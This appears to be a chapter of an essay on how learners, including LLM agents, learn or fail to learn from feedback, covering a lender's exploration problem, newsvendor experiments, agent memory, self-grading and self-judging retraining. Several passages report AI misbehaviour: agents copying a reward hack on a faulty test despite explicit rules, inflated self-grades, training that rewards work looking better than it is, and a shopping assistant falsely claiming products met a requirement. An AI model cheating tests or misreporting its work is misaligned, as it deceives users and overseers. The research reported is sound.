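A lender can easily violate that requirement. Suppose its model estimates that 60% of a certain group repay their loans, and the estimate carries the weight of 100 observed cases. The true rate is 80%. The lender approves a group only if the estimate is at least 70%, so it never lends to this one. It therefore observes no repayments from the group, and the estimate stays at 60% indefinitely.

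The simplest remedy is exploration, which means sometimes choosing an option that does not look best in order to learn about it. If the lender approves 50 randomly chosen applicants from the group each round, 40 of them will repay on average. The expected estimate after the first round is (60 + 40)/150, or 66.7%. After the second it is (60 + 80)/200, or 70%, and ordinary lending can begin. Luck makes the timing uncertain:

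| Trial loans made | Expected estimate | Chance that the estimate is at least 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0% |
| 50 | 66.7% | 5% |
| 100 | 70% | 56% |
| 150 | 72% | 87% |

The more weight the old belief has, the longer the correction takes. If the lender's belief had the weight of 1,000 cases, the lender would need 1,000 trial loans on average to reach 70%.

Suppose the lender earns $300 on each loan that is repaid and loses $700 on each default, so it breaks even at a repayment rate of 70%. If the true rate is 80%, the first 100 trial loans earn $10,000 on average. If the old estimate of 60% is right, they lose $10,000 on average and about 40 borrowers default. The lender has to decide without knowing which rate is right, and a 60% estimate with the weight of 100 cases implies only about a 2% chance that the true rate is above 70%. A learner that is confidently wrong therefore has little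 reason to explore, and somebody who doubts its estimate may have to require it to explore, as Engelmann and Hollard did when they made people trade.

Even when the benefits of exploration outweigh the losses overall, other people may bear those losses. A borrower who defaults on a trial loan can lose their savings or damage their credit record, and may not know that they were part of an experiment. The harm could be worse in other fields. Few people would accept a court that released prisoners at random to see what they did, or a hospital that tested its diagnostic program by sending some patients home. Random approval also treats similar applicants differently, though this objection seems weaker because the alternative is to reject them all.

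Denrell and March argue that, more generally, anything that protects a learner from giving up too early on good options also makes it stick longer with bad ones. If the lender tries lending to twenty groups with low estimates and nineteen of those estimates are right, it goes through nineteen disappointing trials to correct one mistake. It would also have to repeat the trials from time to time, because a group's repayment rate can change.

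The lender can reduce these costs by making smaller loans, or avoid some of them by buying repayment records from a lender that already serves the group. However, that lender's customers may differ from the people the first lender turned away. Players in the voting game also learned from other people's results, including results of the option they had not chosen.

The terms of the trial loans also affect the estimate. If the lender charges trial borrowers a high interest rate because it expects them to default, more of them will. If only 65% repay as a result, the lender can't expect its estimate to reach 70%, however many loans it makes. It could avoid this problem by offering trial borrowers the same terms as other customers.

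Exploration also can't help a learner whose hypotheses don't include the truth. The chart trader could pick trades at random for a year and still blame the losses on bad execution. And trying more options won't help a system that misreads its users' reactions, because it will misread the new reactions too.

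## Learning from feedback without changing the weights

The lender's estimate changes with each result, but a released language model's weights do not, so the model can learn only from text in its context or agent memory. This text can change what the model does, but a model that misreads its results may also misread them when they appear in its context.

### Fifteen rounds of stocking a shop

A newsvendor buys papers in the morning without knowing how many customers will come. Unsold papers are worthless by evening, and each customer who finds the stand empty is a lost sale. Researchers have studied people's choices in this newsvendor problem for decades. It has an exact solution, so they can measure how far anyone's orders are from it.

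Suppose a product sells for p and costs c. Ordering one more unit is worthwhile as long as p times the chance of selling that unit is at least c. The best order is therefore the quantity that demand will stay at or below with probability (p − c)/p. If the price is 12 francs, the cost is 3 francs and demand is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, that probability is 3/4 and the best order is 225. If the cost is 9 francs, the probability is 1/4 and the best order is 75. People tend to order amounts closer to the middle of the range, so they order too few units when the cost is 3 francs and too many when it is 9.

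Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025), in *Large Language Newsvendor*, gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B, models from 2023 and 2024. The task lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers repeated it ten times with different demand. After each round, the model learned what demand had been, how much profit it had made in that round and how much in total. These are the average orders, with human figures from an experiment that Schweitzer and Cachon published in 2000:

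| | Cost of 3 francs | Cost of 9 francs |
|---|---|---|
| Best order | 225 | 75 |
| People | 177 | 134 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 |

All three models had the human bias, and for the expensive product their bias was stronger than people's. GPT-4 ordered almost the same amount at both costs, although tripling the cost should have cut its order by two thirds. Someone who always orders 175 units at a cost of 9 francs loses about 84 francs a round on average. The best order would earn about 114 francs, and the average human order about 46.

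Fifteen rounds of results did little to correct this. Liu and colleagues estimated how the gap between a model's order and the best order changed from round to round. In five of the six cases in the table, the gap grew slightly. It shrank only for LLaMA-8B with the expensive product, by about 0.4 units a round. At that pace, the model would need more than 200 rounds to reach the best order. With other patterns of demand, some gaps grew and others shrank.

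The results may have been too noisy to learn from, since a model that ordered 175 expensive units every round would still finish 15 rounds with a profit about one time in three. But the models also reacted too strongly to the results. They knew the range of demand from the start, so the latest figure didn't help them predict demand in the next round. After its largest misses, GPT-4o still moved its order towards the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on which product came first. People did so in 17% to 38% of cases and usually left their orders unchanged. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, also found that models making repeated choices react strongly to the most recent outcomes.

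Giving the models the formula for the best order helped much more than feedback. In another experiment, the prompt included this formula and demand ranged from 901 to 1,200. GPT-4o's average orders were within about one unit of the best. GPT-4 ordered 13 units too few of the cheap product and 5 too many of the expensive one, compared with 43 too few and 100 too many in the first experiment. Only LLaMA-8B, which made mistakes in the calculation, remained far from the best order.

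Liu and colleagues conclude that the biases persist even with the formula and must therefore come from the models' architecture. Their figures don't support this well, since the formula nearly eliminated GPT-4o's bias, and GPT-4's bias was much smaller with it. It seems more likely that the models had not worked out the right rule and could not learn it from the results, but two of them could follow it once they were given it. But GPT-4 did not follow it reliably. It sometimes calculated the best order and then moved away from it to reduce what it called risk. When it had the formula for the original range of demand, its error with the expensive product grew by 1.2 units a round.

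### Newer models and dead ends

Current models calculate much more reliably, so we can probably infer little about them from the size of these errors. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a task that no formula solves. An agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents. The researchers generated 1,000 collections about invented people and events, so the answers could not have been in the models' training data.

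In one experiment, Xiao and Yu gave some agents a context that already contained ten failed search steps, and others a neutral history of the same length. For eight of the nine models compared, agents with the failed steps switched to a productive strategy less often, even though such clear feedback should encourage an agent to try something else. The difference was 64 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 15 for Claude Opus 5 and 5 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

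The models may just have continued the pattern in the prompt. They probably weren't showing the sunk cost effect, which is people's tendency to stick with a failing project because they have already put so much into it. It made no detectable difference whether the prompt described the failed steps as the agent's own work or someone else's.

In another experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. This lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44 for the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, but had almost no effect on Claude Opus 5. The two GPT models often chose searches that never brought up the documents supporting the right answer, so, like the lender, they missed the evidence against their belief because of their own choices. Accuracy also fell by 15 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 21 for GLM-5, even though their searches turned up the opposing documents as often as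 before, so better searching would not have been enough for these two models. Xiao and Yu also tried instructing agents to look for opposing evidence, but opening more of it sometimes coincided with lower accuracy.

The bias can also depend on how the model gets its information. Xiao and Yu swapped the order of two search results, one supporting the right answer and one supporting a wrong answer. When the misleading result came first, nine of the ten models gave the wrong answer clearly more often, by 8 to 66 percentage points. When the researchers put all the evidence into the context at the start, they detected an effect of order in only one model. A developer who ran only the second test would have concluded that nearly all the models were free of the bias. However, the documents were only about a sentence long, and the agents had just three actions before they had to answer, so the effects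 could be smaller in ordinary research.

### Copying a rejected cheat

An agent's context can also contain the results of other agents' work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what agents learn from those results, using programming problems in which one test was wrong and a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and told them to report any task they could not complete. Because these rules were explicit, breaking them counted as cheating.

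Only 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a record of what their teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a cheat an automatic check had marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Other models copied too. With a single accepted cheat in the record, GPT-4.1 cheated in 86% of cases instead of 9%, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 58% instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

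The automatic check was a proxy reward that favoured cheating, so the spread of cheating is perhaps unsurprising. But correcting the reward solved only part of the problem. Vaid replaced the automatic check with an AI reviewer, which rejected 171 of 172 cheats. Of the agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always along with its rejection, 34% cheated anyway. In a different experiment, the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, which lowered the rate of copying from 96% to 68%.

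Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. The model may treat the accepted label as permission, and the record also shows it how to cheat. The second would explain why labelling a cheat as rejected only partly prevents copying. Every honest program fails the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat shows the model a way to pass it. Reinforcement learning makes a poorly scored action less likely, but a model can still imitate a poorly scored action that appears in its context. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might therefore work better than labelling them, but Vaid did not test this.

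Warnings from honest teammates helped most when nobody had accepted the cheat yet. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

In this case, the effect lasted through the conversation, but starting a new session removed most of it. When agents went on to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

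### From a chance failure to a written lesson

Written notes can preserve other mistakes. In a typical memory system, the model writes a short lesson after a run succeeds or fails, and the system stores it. In a later session, the model doesn't remember the run, but it reads the lesson and makes its own decision. A wrong lesson does harm if the model follows it.

One way to draw a wrong lesson is to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time. Psychologists call this outcome bias. Driving home drunk is a bad decision even if the driver arrives safely, and a patient who dies in an operation that nearly everyone survives may still have been right to choose it.

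*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether agents pass on this error through their notes. Each of the 256 invented scenarios included a routine task, two tools for it, and a log of how often each tool had worked. In one example, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of its last 240 runs and the worse tool in 145 of 240. Another failure would lower the better tool's success rate only from 84.2% to 83.8%, so that tool would remain the obvious choice.

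For each scenario, Nakayashiki scripted a previous run in which an agent used one of the tools and either succeeded or failed. A model read about this run and wrote a lesson, using instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system that words them differently after successes and failures. A new session of the same model then received the complete log, the result of the previous run and one note, and chose a tool. The note was either the lesson or a comparison note, such as an irrelevant fact about the task. The new session therefore had everything it needed to see that a lesson was misleading. Nakayashiki collected 90,084 answers from 11 models and published the analysis plan before running the experiment.

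After the better tool failed by chance, models that had read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases, compared with 0.4% for models that had read an irrelevant note. Both groups knew about the failure, so the difference came from the lesson. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the same lesson chose the worse tool in only 0.2% of cases, so the lesson did not mislead them by itself.

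Not all of these choices were clear mistakes. In half of the scenarios, the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, and the lesson raised the share of worse choices by about 4 percentage points. In the other half, without that statement, the lesson raised the share by about 18 points. A reader who doesn't know that failures are independent could reasonably suspect that the tool is still broken, but the lesson gave the reader no new evidence.

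Some of the lessons were sensible advice for a different situation. Qwen 3.8 Max, for example, wrote that an agent should try the other backup tool immediately if the first one fails, which is reasonable within a single run. In the next session, the agent applied this advice to a new run and started with the worse tool. In another scenario, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that "One failure is expected variance" and advised keeping the better tool.

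Good luck had almost no such effect. After the worse tool succeeded by luck, the models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with an irrelevant note. Nakayashiki suggests that the instructions may explain the difference. After a failure in ReasoningBank, the writer is instructed to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it next time, which implies that somebody made a mistake. If an agent abandons a good tool for this reason, the hot stove effect can make the mistake last.

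Nakayashiki tried two remedies. One added three sentences to the instructions, asking the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what the agent knew beforehand. The other used the same instructions after successes and failures, and let the writer say that nothing needed to change. The table gives the share of worse choices after a chance failure of the better tool:

| Model | Irrelevant note | Usual lesson | Writer judges the decision | Same instructions, change optional |
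|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 5.1% | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0% | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 12.5% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0% | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 0% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% |
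| Qwen 3.8 Max | 4.3% | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Average of all 11 | 0.4% | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% |

Three of the models never made the mistake, and one made it in almost two fifths of cases, so the average describes few of them well. The effects of the remedies also varied by model. Asking the writer to judge the decision eliminated the problem in Gemini 3.8 Flash but made little difference in Kimi K3, and neither remedy clearly helped Mistral Large 4. A developer would have to test each combination of model and instructions separately.

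The single set of instructions worked better on average, but it combined two changes, so it's unclear which of them mattered. It may also have a drawback that this experiment could not detect, because every failure in the scenarios was bad luck. In real use, tools sometimes do break, and an agent that is allowed to leave things as they are may keep using a broken one. Denrell and March describe this trade-off.

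Nakayashiki also planted notes with an unexplained instruction to use the worse tool. Kimi K3 never followed these notes and Grok 4.7 almost never did, but both followed their own misleading lessons in more than a tenth of cases. Testing whether an agent resists planted notes would therefore have missed this weakness.

### Memories from another job

The notes in that experiment were about the same task that the agent faced next. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examined what happens when an agent takes its memories to a different task. Agents running GPT-4o-mini took part in a simulated economy or a simulated social network, then took a test of cognitive biases with or without their memories.

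Memories of the economy strengthened the endowment effect and weakened loss aversion. Memories of the social network strengthened other biases, including favouritism towards one's own group. Kuroki and colleagues suggest that owning things in the economy made the agents more attached to them, while regular gains and losses made them less sensitive to losses. They did not test this explanation, and they ran the experiment only three times, on a small model that is now old.

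The combination is odd because many economists explain the endowment effect by loss aversion, saying that people hold on to a mug because giving it up feels like a loss. If loss aversion also caused the model's endowment effect, the two biases should have weakened together. The tests may measure separate habits in this model. A developer who sees one bias shrink after an agent has gained experience therefore can't assume that similar biases have shrunk.

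Experience had the opposite effect on List's collectors, but they had practised the kind of swap they were tested on. The agents' memories contained no feedback on whether their answers on the bias test were right. The agents' biases changed as a side effect of carrying unrelated text into a new task, which could happen to any assistant that keeps one memory for several kinds of work.

### Agents that grade their own work

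Nakayashiki's agents at least got definite feedback on whether a run had succeeded. In ordinary use, agents often get no such feedback, so some memory systems have the model grade its own work, store the grade with the answer, and show both to the model in later sessions.

Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, measured how generous these grades are. On factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 31% of its own wrong answers as correct, compared with 41% for GPT-5.4 and 54% for the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. A wrong answer with a good grade then becomes an example for later answers.

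Researchers followed this process in an agent that answered 1,534 questions by writing database queries. For each question, the agent looked up the four most similar earlier cases with their grades, wrote a query, graded it and stored the result. It made errors on 61% of questions when all four cases were wrong answers marked as correct, and on 32% when none were. Hard questions might have caused both the misgraded cases and the new errors, but the pattern also appeared within groups of similarly difficult questions.

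A short calculation shows how the errors feed on themselves. Let p be the share of wrong answers among the memories that the agent has marked as correct. From their data, Asadolahi and colleagues estimate the agent's error rate as e = 0.32 + 0.38p. The agent approves 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones, so the share of wrong answers among newly approved memories is

0.76e / (0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)).

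If memories had no influence, the error rate e would stay at 32%, and 28% of approved memories would be wrong. But when 28% of approved memories are wrong, the error rate rises to 43%, and 39% of the next approved memories are wrong, which raises the error rate again. The share of approved memories that are wrong levels off at about 45%, close to the 42% that the researchers observed. Errors become much more common than generous grading alone would make them, but they don't fill the whole memory.

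Having a stronger model check the grades helps only if the checker makes different mistakes. Suppose the stored grade of a memory is too high by b and the checker's grade is too high by βb. If the system moves the stored grade a fraction α of the way towards the checker's, the remaining error is (1 − α(1 − β))b. Adopting the checker's grade completely (α = 1) removes the error if the checker does not share the bias (β = 0), but no value of α changes the error if the checker is equally biased (β = 1).

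The AI judges in the study shared much of the bias. Asadolahi and colleagues used different checkers to correct Claude Haiku 4.5's grades, and measured the correlation between the grades and the truth, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.22 before correction. It rose to 0.32 with GPT-5.4 as the checker, to only 0.27 with the averaged verdicts of three GPT-5.4 models of different sizes, and to 0.81 with a checker that looked up outside evidence.

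For the database agent, the researchers' method, LUCID, uses simple checks that don't require knowing the correct answer. It lowers the grade of a stored query if the query crashes, gives different results when run twice, or returns nothing when the question calls for an answer. It also lowers the grade if the query searches for a name that is not in the question, since the agent probably copied that name from an earlier case. About 90% of the memories these checks flagged were wrong.

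The agent answered 52.4% of the questions correctly without any memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% with LUCID. These are averages of two runs. LUCID beat self-graded memory by 1.9 percentage points in one run and 3.9 in the other. Self-graded memory helped slightly, but it could have helped more than twice as much without the wrong answers stored in it.

These scores measure task performance. LUCID also corrected some of the inflated grades, which reduced a bias in the agent's memory, but the model kept overrating its new answers just as before. If the developer switched the checks off, wrong answers with good grades would build up again. The method also depends on work that can visibly fail, such as a database query that can crash, so it would not suit a task like recommending a face cream.

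Deleting wrong entries from the memory corrects the error only if the developer has not already trained the next version of the model on the same self-approved work.

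## Retraining on daily work and who judges success

When a developer trains a model on its own approved work, each day's results shape the next day's behaviour. The model attempts its tasks, and a customer or software reacts to each attempt. A judge, which may be a person, a program or the model itself, then decides which attempts succeeded. Training that night makes the model more likely to repeat the approved attempts.

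If the judge approves a failure, retraining teaches the model to repeat it. The model does worse work the next day, which leaves the judge fewer successes to choose from. Retraining can therefore improve a model or ruin it, depending largely on how often the judge is right.

### Puzzles that report every move

Dong and colleagues tested such a loop under favourable conditions. Their models played two text puzzles. In Frozen Lake, the player crosses a nine-square grid without stepping into either of two holes. In Sokoban, the player pushes a box onto a target. The instructions omitted the rules, but after every move the models received a description of what had happened, such as hitting a wall, falling into a hole or reaching the goal.

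The method has two stages. First, the model reads records of its games and writes notes about the likely rules and good strategies. Second, training transfers these notes into the model's weights. A frozen copy of the model has the notes e and the game so far, x, in its context, while the model in training has only x. Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between their probabilities for each next word, π<sub>θ</sub>(· | x) and π<sub>frozen</sub>(· | e, x), so the model learns to play without the notes as it would with them. The improved model then plays more games and writes new notes, and the cycle repeats.

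A model with 1.7 billion weights at first solved 7.3% of Frozen Lake maps it had not trained on. It solved 23.8% with its notes in the context and 31.1% after training had moved them into the weights. On Sokoban, a model with 4 billion weights rose from 7.5% to 18.2% with notes in the context and 21.4% after training. The notes were essential, because training on the raw game records instead brought the Sokoban model only to 7.8%. It also mattered which model wrote them, as the smaller model reached only 22.7% on Frozen Lake with notes from the larger one.

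These are large gains from a low start, though the smaller model still failed on more than two thirds of the nine-square maps. In the games, the models also received an accurate description of the result of every move, which few customers could give.

### Five ways to judge a shopping assistant

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied what happens when the judge is less reliable. In the main experiments, a model with 0.6 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone, worked as an assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. It handled 30 requests a day, and a simulated customer reacted to each result. Nightly training used the day's approved attempts and a stock of recent ones, and changed only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the frozen model.

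An exam on 50 other requests tracked the assistant's progress. It scored each purchase from 0 to 100 by how well the product matched the request, and gave 0 if the assistant bought nothing. Kongsilp carried out 127 separate runs in all, some of them lasting a simulated year. In the first experiment, the assistant started at about 13 points, and these were the average scores after 14 days:

| Who judged the attempts | Basis for the judgment | Score on day 14 |
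|---|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring | The true outcome | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The customer's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | A record of what it did and bought | 27.0 |
| The model itself | The same record and the customer's words | 23.1 |
| Nobody (no training) | None | 14.2 |

Self-judgment looked promising after a week. The model averaged 55 points on day 7 with only its own record to judge by, not far below the 62 it reached with true outcomes. A week later it had lost most of the gain. All nine self-judging runs that were completed scored lower at the end than on day 7, so a developer who stopped measuring after a week would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

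More time did not help the model when it judged itself with the customer's words in view. Across five year-long runs, its average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to the starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single year-long run with true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Kongsilp also tried four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, and the self-judging model declined with all of them.

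The conditions differed in more than the judge. When attempts were judged by anything other than the true outcome, the assistant got a second try after a rejection, and training also used pairs of failed and corrected attempts. Kongsilp did not test self-judgment without this extra training or true outcomes with it, so the extra training may explain some of the decline.

### When customers say thanks for trying

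Kongsilp's alternative to self-judgment was a separate small model that read the customer's reaction. It saw the request, the customer's words and what the customer did next, but never the purchase. Its weights stayed frozen, so the assistant's training could not change the standard of judgment. Kongsilp built three versions of this reader, each meant to fix a weakness in the one before:

| Reader | Simulated customers | Average score on day 14 | Individual runs |
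|---|---|---|---|
| First | Reacted plainly to the result | 39.7 | Four at 34 to 59, one at 6 |
| Second | Could be polite, vague or silent | 22.5 | Two at 55 and 57, three at 0 to 3 |
| Third | Could be polite, vague or silent | 45.1 | Four at 53 to 60, one at 0 |

The second reader failed because it scored polite thanks as approval. When the assistant bought nothing for a customer who had asked for men's loafers, the customer wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader gave this the top score. In three of the five runs, the assistant learned from one to three such reactions on the first night, scored between 0 and 3 the next morning and never recovered. An assistant that buys nothing has almost no successes to learn from but still receives polite thanks, so at least 96% of the lessons in those three runs were failed attempts.

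The third reader first checked whether the reaction gave a clear verdict on the result, and scored it only if it did. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) likewise warns that a user's reply may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change to a model. On recorded reactions, the third reader mistook 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints for success, compared with 15.8% for the second reader. The true improvement may be smaller, because the guide for labelling the third reader's training data included a sentence almost identical to the loafers customer's. Even with this reader, one run collapsed after a single polite give-up on the first night.

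The other four runs scored close to the runs with true outcomes for two weeks, then declined. They scored 36 to 44 on day 30 and 9 to 22 on day 60, while runs with true outcomes still averaged 62. Failures made up only 2% to 10% of what these four runs learned from, so they don't obviously explain the decline.

The assistant had few lessons, about two a day, compared with 20 or 21 when it learned from the true outcome. After a perfect purchase, 40% of the simulated customers said nothing, and the cautious reader also did not count many of the acceptances it saw. As a result, the assistant learned from only 10% to 13% of its good attempts.

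Kongsilp doubts that a shortage of lessons alone explains the decline, because runs with the first reader had even fewer lessons yet kept their gains to day 14. But those runs ended on day 14, when the third reader's runs were also still doing well. Limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day would be a better test, and Kongsilp proposes it as a next step.

### How much damage a wrong lesson does

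Across 97 runs, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons in the first two weeks usually had lower scores on day 14. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that ranking the runs by share of failures exactly reversed their ranking by score.

The correlation probably exaggerates the effect of bad lessons. An assistant that has already collapsed produces almost nothing but failures, so a low score also causes a high share of failed lessons. Runs with true outcomes also strengthen the correlation, because they had no failed lessons and high scores. Without those runs, the correlation was −0.61, and among self-judging runs the share of failed lessons was only weakly related to the final score.

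The first night provides better evidence because all runs began at about the same level. Of the 20 main runs with a separate reader, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those seven ended at 0 to 3 points. Of the other 13, one never learned anything and ended at 6, and the rest ended at 28 or above. Kongsilp did not assign the bad lessons at random, but the version of the reader alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

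A single lesson could do so much damage partly because the assistant had learned a simple skill, pressing the buy button. Before training, it completed a purchase on only 19% of exam requests, and those purchases averaged 67 points, for an overall score of about 13. After 14 days of training with true outcomes, it completed 99% of purchases at an average of 63 points, for a score of 62. Its choice of products was no better than before. The collapsed runs had almost stopped buying, completing only 4% of purchases. Training on an attempt that ends without a purchase teaches the assistant not to buy, whereas a subtler skill might survive a few bad lessons.

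Kongsilp's experiments therefore measure how well the model finishes tasks. They don't show whether experience removed a bias the model already had, such as a preference for familiar brands. Even the true-outcome judge would probably leave that preference in place, because it approved any purchase that scored at least half marks, whatever the brand.

### Larger models as their own judges

Kongsilp suggests that larger models may judge themselves better and so decline less. No one seems to have published a test of this that retrains a large model every night for weeks. *Learning on the Job* used much larger models, Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5, and gave them true feedback from outside, but kept their weights fixed. The closest evidence on self-judgment comes from mathematics, where researchers have trained models by having them answer each problem several times and rewarding the answers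 that match the most common one.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model of 7 billion weights by rewarding it when its answers to the same problem agreed. On two of three collections of problems, it improved about as much as it did when they trained it on the correct answers. On the third, its accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while its reward jumped. By the end it was writing nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem, which earned a high reward because the answers agreed.

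*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) explains both the early gain and the later collapse. Rewards that a model derives from its own answers strengthen whatever it already prefers, which helps while its preferred answers are mostly right. When the researchers trained a small model on 25 problems one at a time, rewarding its confidence, its main answer changed from wrong to right, or the reverse, in only three cases. In the other 22, it became surer of the answer it already had.

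Outside mathematics, a reward for self-agreement could also strengthen biases, because it doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose an assistant recommends the famous face cream 60% of the time, and receives 1 point whenever it agrees with its own majority answer and 0 otherwise. In the idealised formula for reinforcement learning, with β = 1, each round multiplies the odds of the famous cream by e, or about 2.7. Its share rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. No study has tested this example.

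Larger size did not prevent collapse in He and colleagues' experiments. A model with 4 billion weights collapsed sooner than a related one with 1.7 billion, and one with 8 billion collapsed sooner than one with 3 billion. Two pairs are too few to show a general pattern, and all of these models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also found that prolonged training with rewards for self-agreement or confidence harmed every model it tested except a small one specialised in mathematics. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) recommends checking any gain from such rewards on several models.

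Self-judgment worked in some conditions. In He and colleagues' experiments, training on 32 or 128 problems caused no collapse over 600 steps, but training on 512 or more did. After training on only 30 competition problems, a model with 7 billion weights solved 68% of them. Before training, the most common of its 1,024 answers to each problem was right 51% of the time, so the model had learned to do more than repeat its usual answer.

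Models also kept improving on a puzzle in which they had to combine given numbers to reach a target. They checked their own solutions, which takes only simple arithmetic even though finding a solution is hard. A shopping assistant could likewise check a price or a size, but it would have more trouble checking whether it had overlooked a better product from an unknown brand.

### Learning from users' replies

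A user's reply at least gives the model information it did not have. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) used 14,000 real conversations to train models with 4 to 8 billion weights. Their method compares the probability of each word in an answer before and after the model sees the user's next message. Suppose a user asks for a yes or no, receives a longer answer and complains. If the complaint lowers the probability of an extra word from 50% to 5%, the training signal for that word is ln(0.05/0.50), or about −2.3, and the model becomes less likely to use the word in future.

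The gains were mostly small. The model with 8 billion weights went from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions and did not get worse on any other test. One with 4 billion weights gained 8.2 percentage points on a test of how often a judge prefers its answers, but lost 1.2 on difficult mathematics and coding. These results do not show what would happen if a model kept learning from reactions to its own changing work, because two older OpenAI models had written the answers in these conversations and the training was not a long series of daily updates.

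*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to this by updating models while simulated users worked with them. A judge model read each user's reply and scored the answer before it. The users were a student who did not want homework to look AI-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. A model with 4 billion weights took about 10 sessions on average to start meeting each user's wishes from its first answer, and one with 32 billion took about 12.

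Wang and colleagues measured whether the model satisfied these preferences, not whether its work was correct. The teaching assistant, for example, counted grading as detailed if it was at least 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so a long but mistaken assessment would have passed. Wang and colleagues also warn that misleading corrections from users could poison a model that learns from them directly.

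### When the customer cannot see the outcome

Even an honest customer who gives a clear verdict may be wrong about the result. In Kongsilp's last experiment, the assistant moved to τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. The customer, played by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, sees only the conversation. In one case the customer asked the agent to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do so, but the customer called the result perfect and thanked the agent.

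The third reader interpreted such thanks correctly as sincere approval. Yet 80% of the conversations it approved for training were failures. These are the results for the model with 1.7 billion weights, averaged over three runs, as the share of test tasks it completed before and after 30 days:

| Judge | Airline | Retail | Telecom (never practised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | 28% → 35% | 11% → 6% | 32% → 10% |
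| Reader of customers' reactions | 25% → 2% | 11% → 3% | 33% → 8% |

The harm from the reader's mistakes is clearest in the airline results. Telecom results declined even with true outcomes, perhaps because about three quarters of the lessons came from airline tasks. Kongsilp ran no comparison without training, and changes of less than about 10 percentage points could be chance. The smaller model declined less with the reader, from 21% to 15% over all tasks, but it also fell to 13% with true outcomes.

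The customer's ignorance does more damage when success is rare. In retail conversations recorded before any training, the reader approved 50% of the successes and only 6% of the failures. But an agent that completes 11% of its tasks fails about eight times for every success, so about half of the approved conversations would be failures. Esponda and colleagues' students neglected the same kind of base rate. In airline conversations, the reader approved 6% of the successes and 30% of the failures, so approved conversations were more likely to be failures than the others were. Some airline requests should be refused, which may be why customers were less pleased with successes.

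*When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses this problem mathematically. If people can see only part of the work they rate, but training treats their ratings as fully informed, training can reward a system for making its work look better than it is. Knowing what the raters could see helps, but it doesn't always solve the problem, because the same ratings can fit several accounts of what people want.

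Customers who are asked for a rating later can have more information to judge by. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants with 7 or 8 billion weights on ratings from simulated customers who could not see the products' full details. A purchase was worth −1 if it failed the customer's requirement and up to 1 if it met the requirement cheaply, while buying nothing was worth 0. When customers rated the conversation immediately, training raised their satisfaction but lowered the average value of their decisions to below zero. One assistant claimed that two products had the 8K screen resolution the customer wanted, though neither did.

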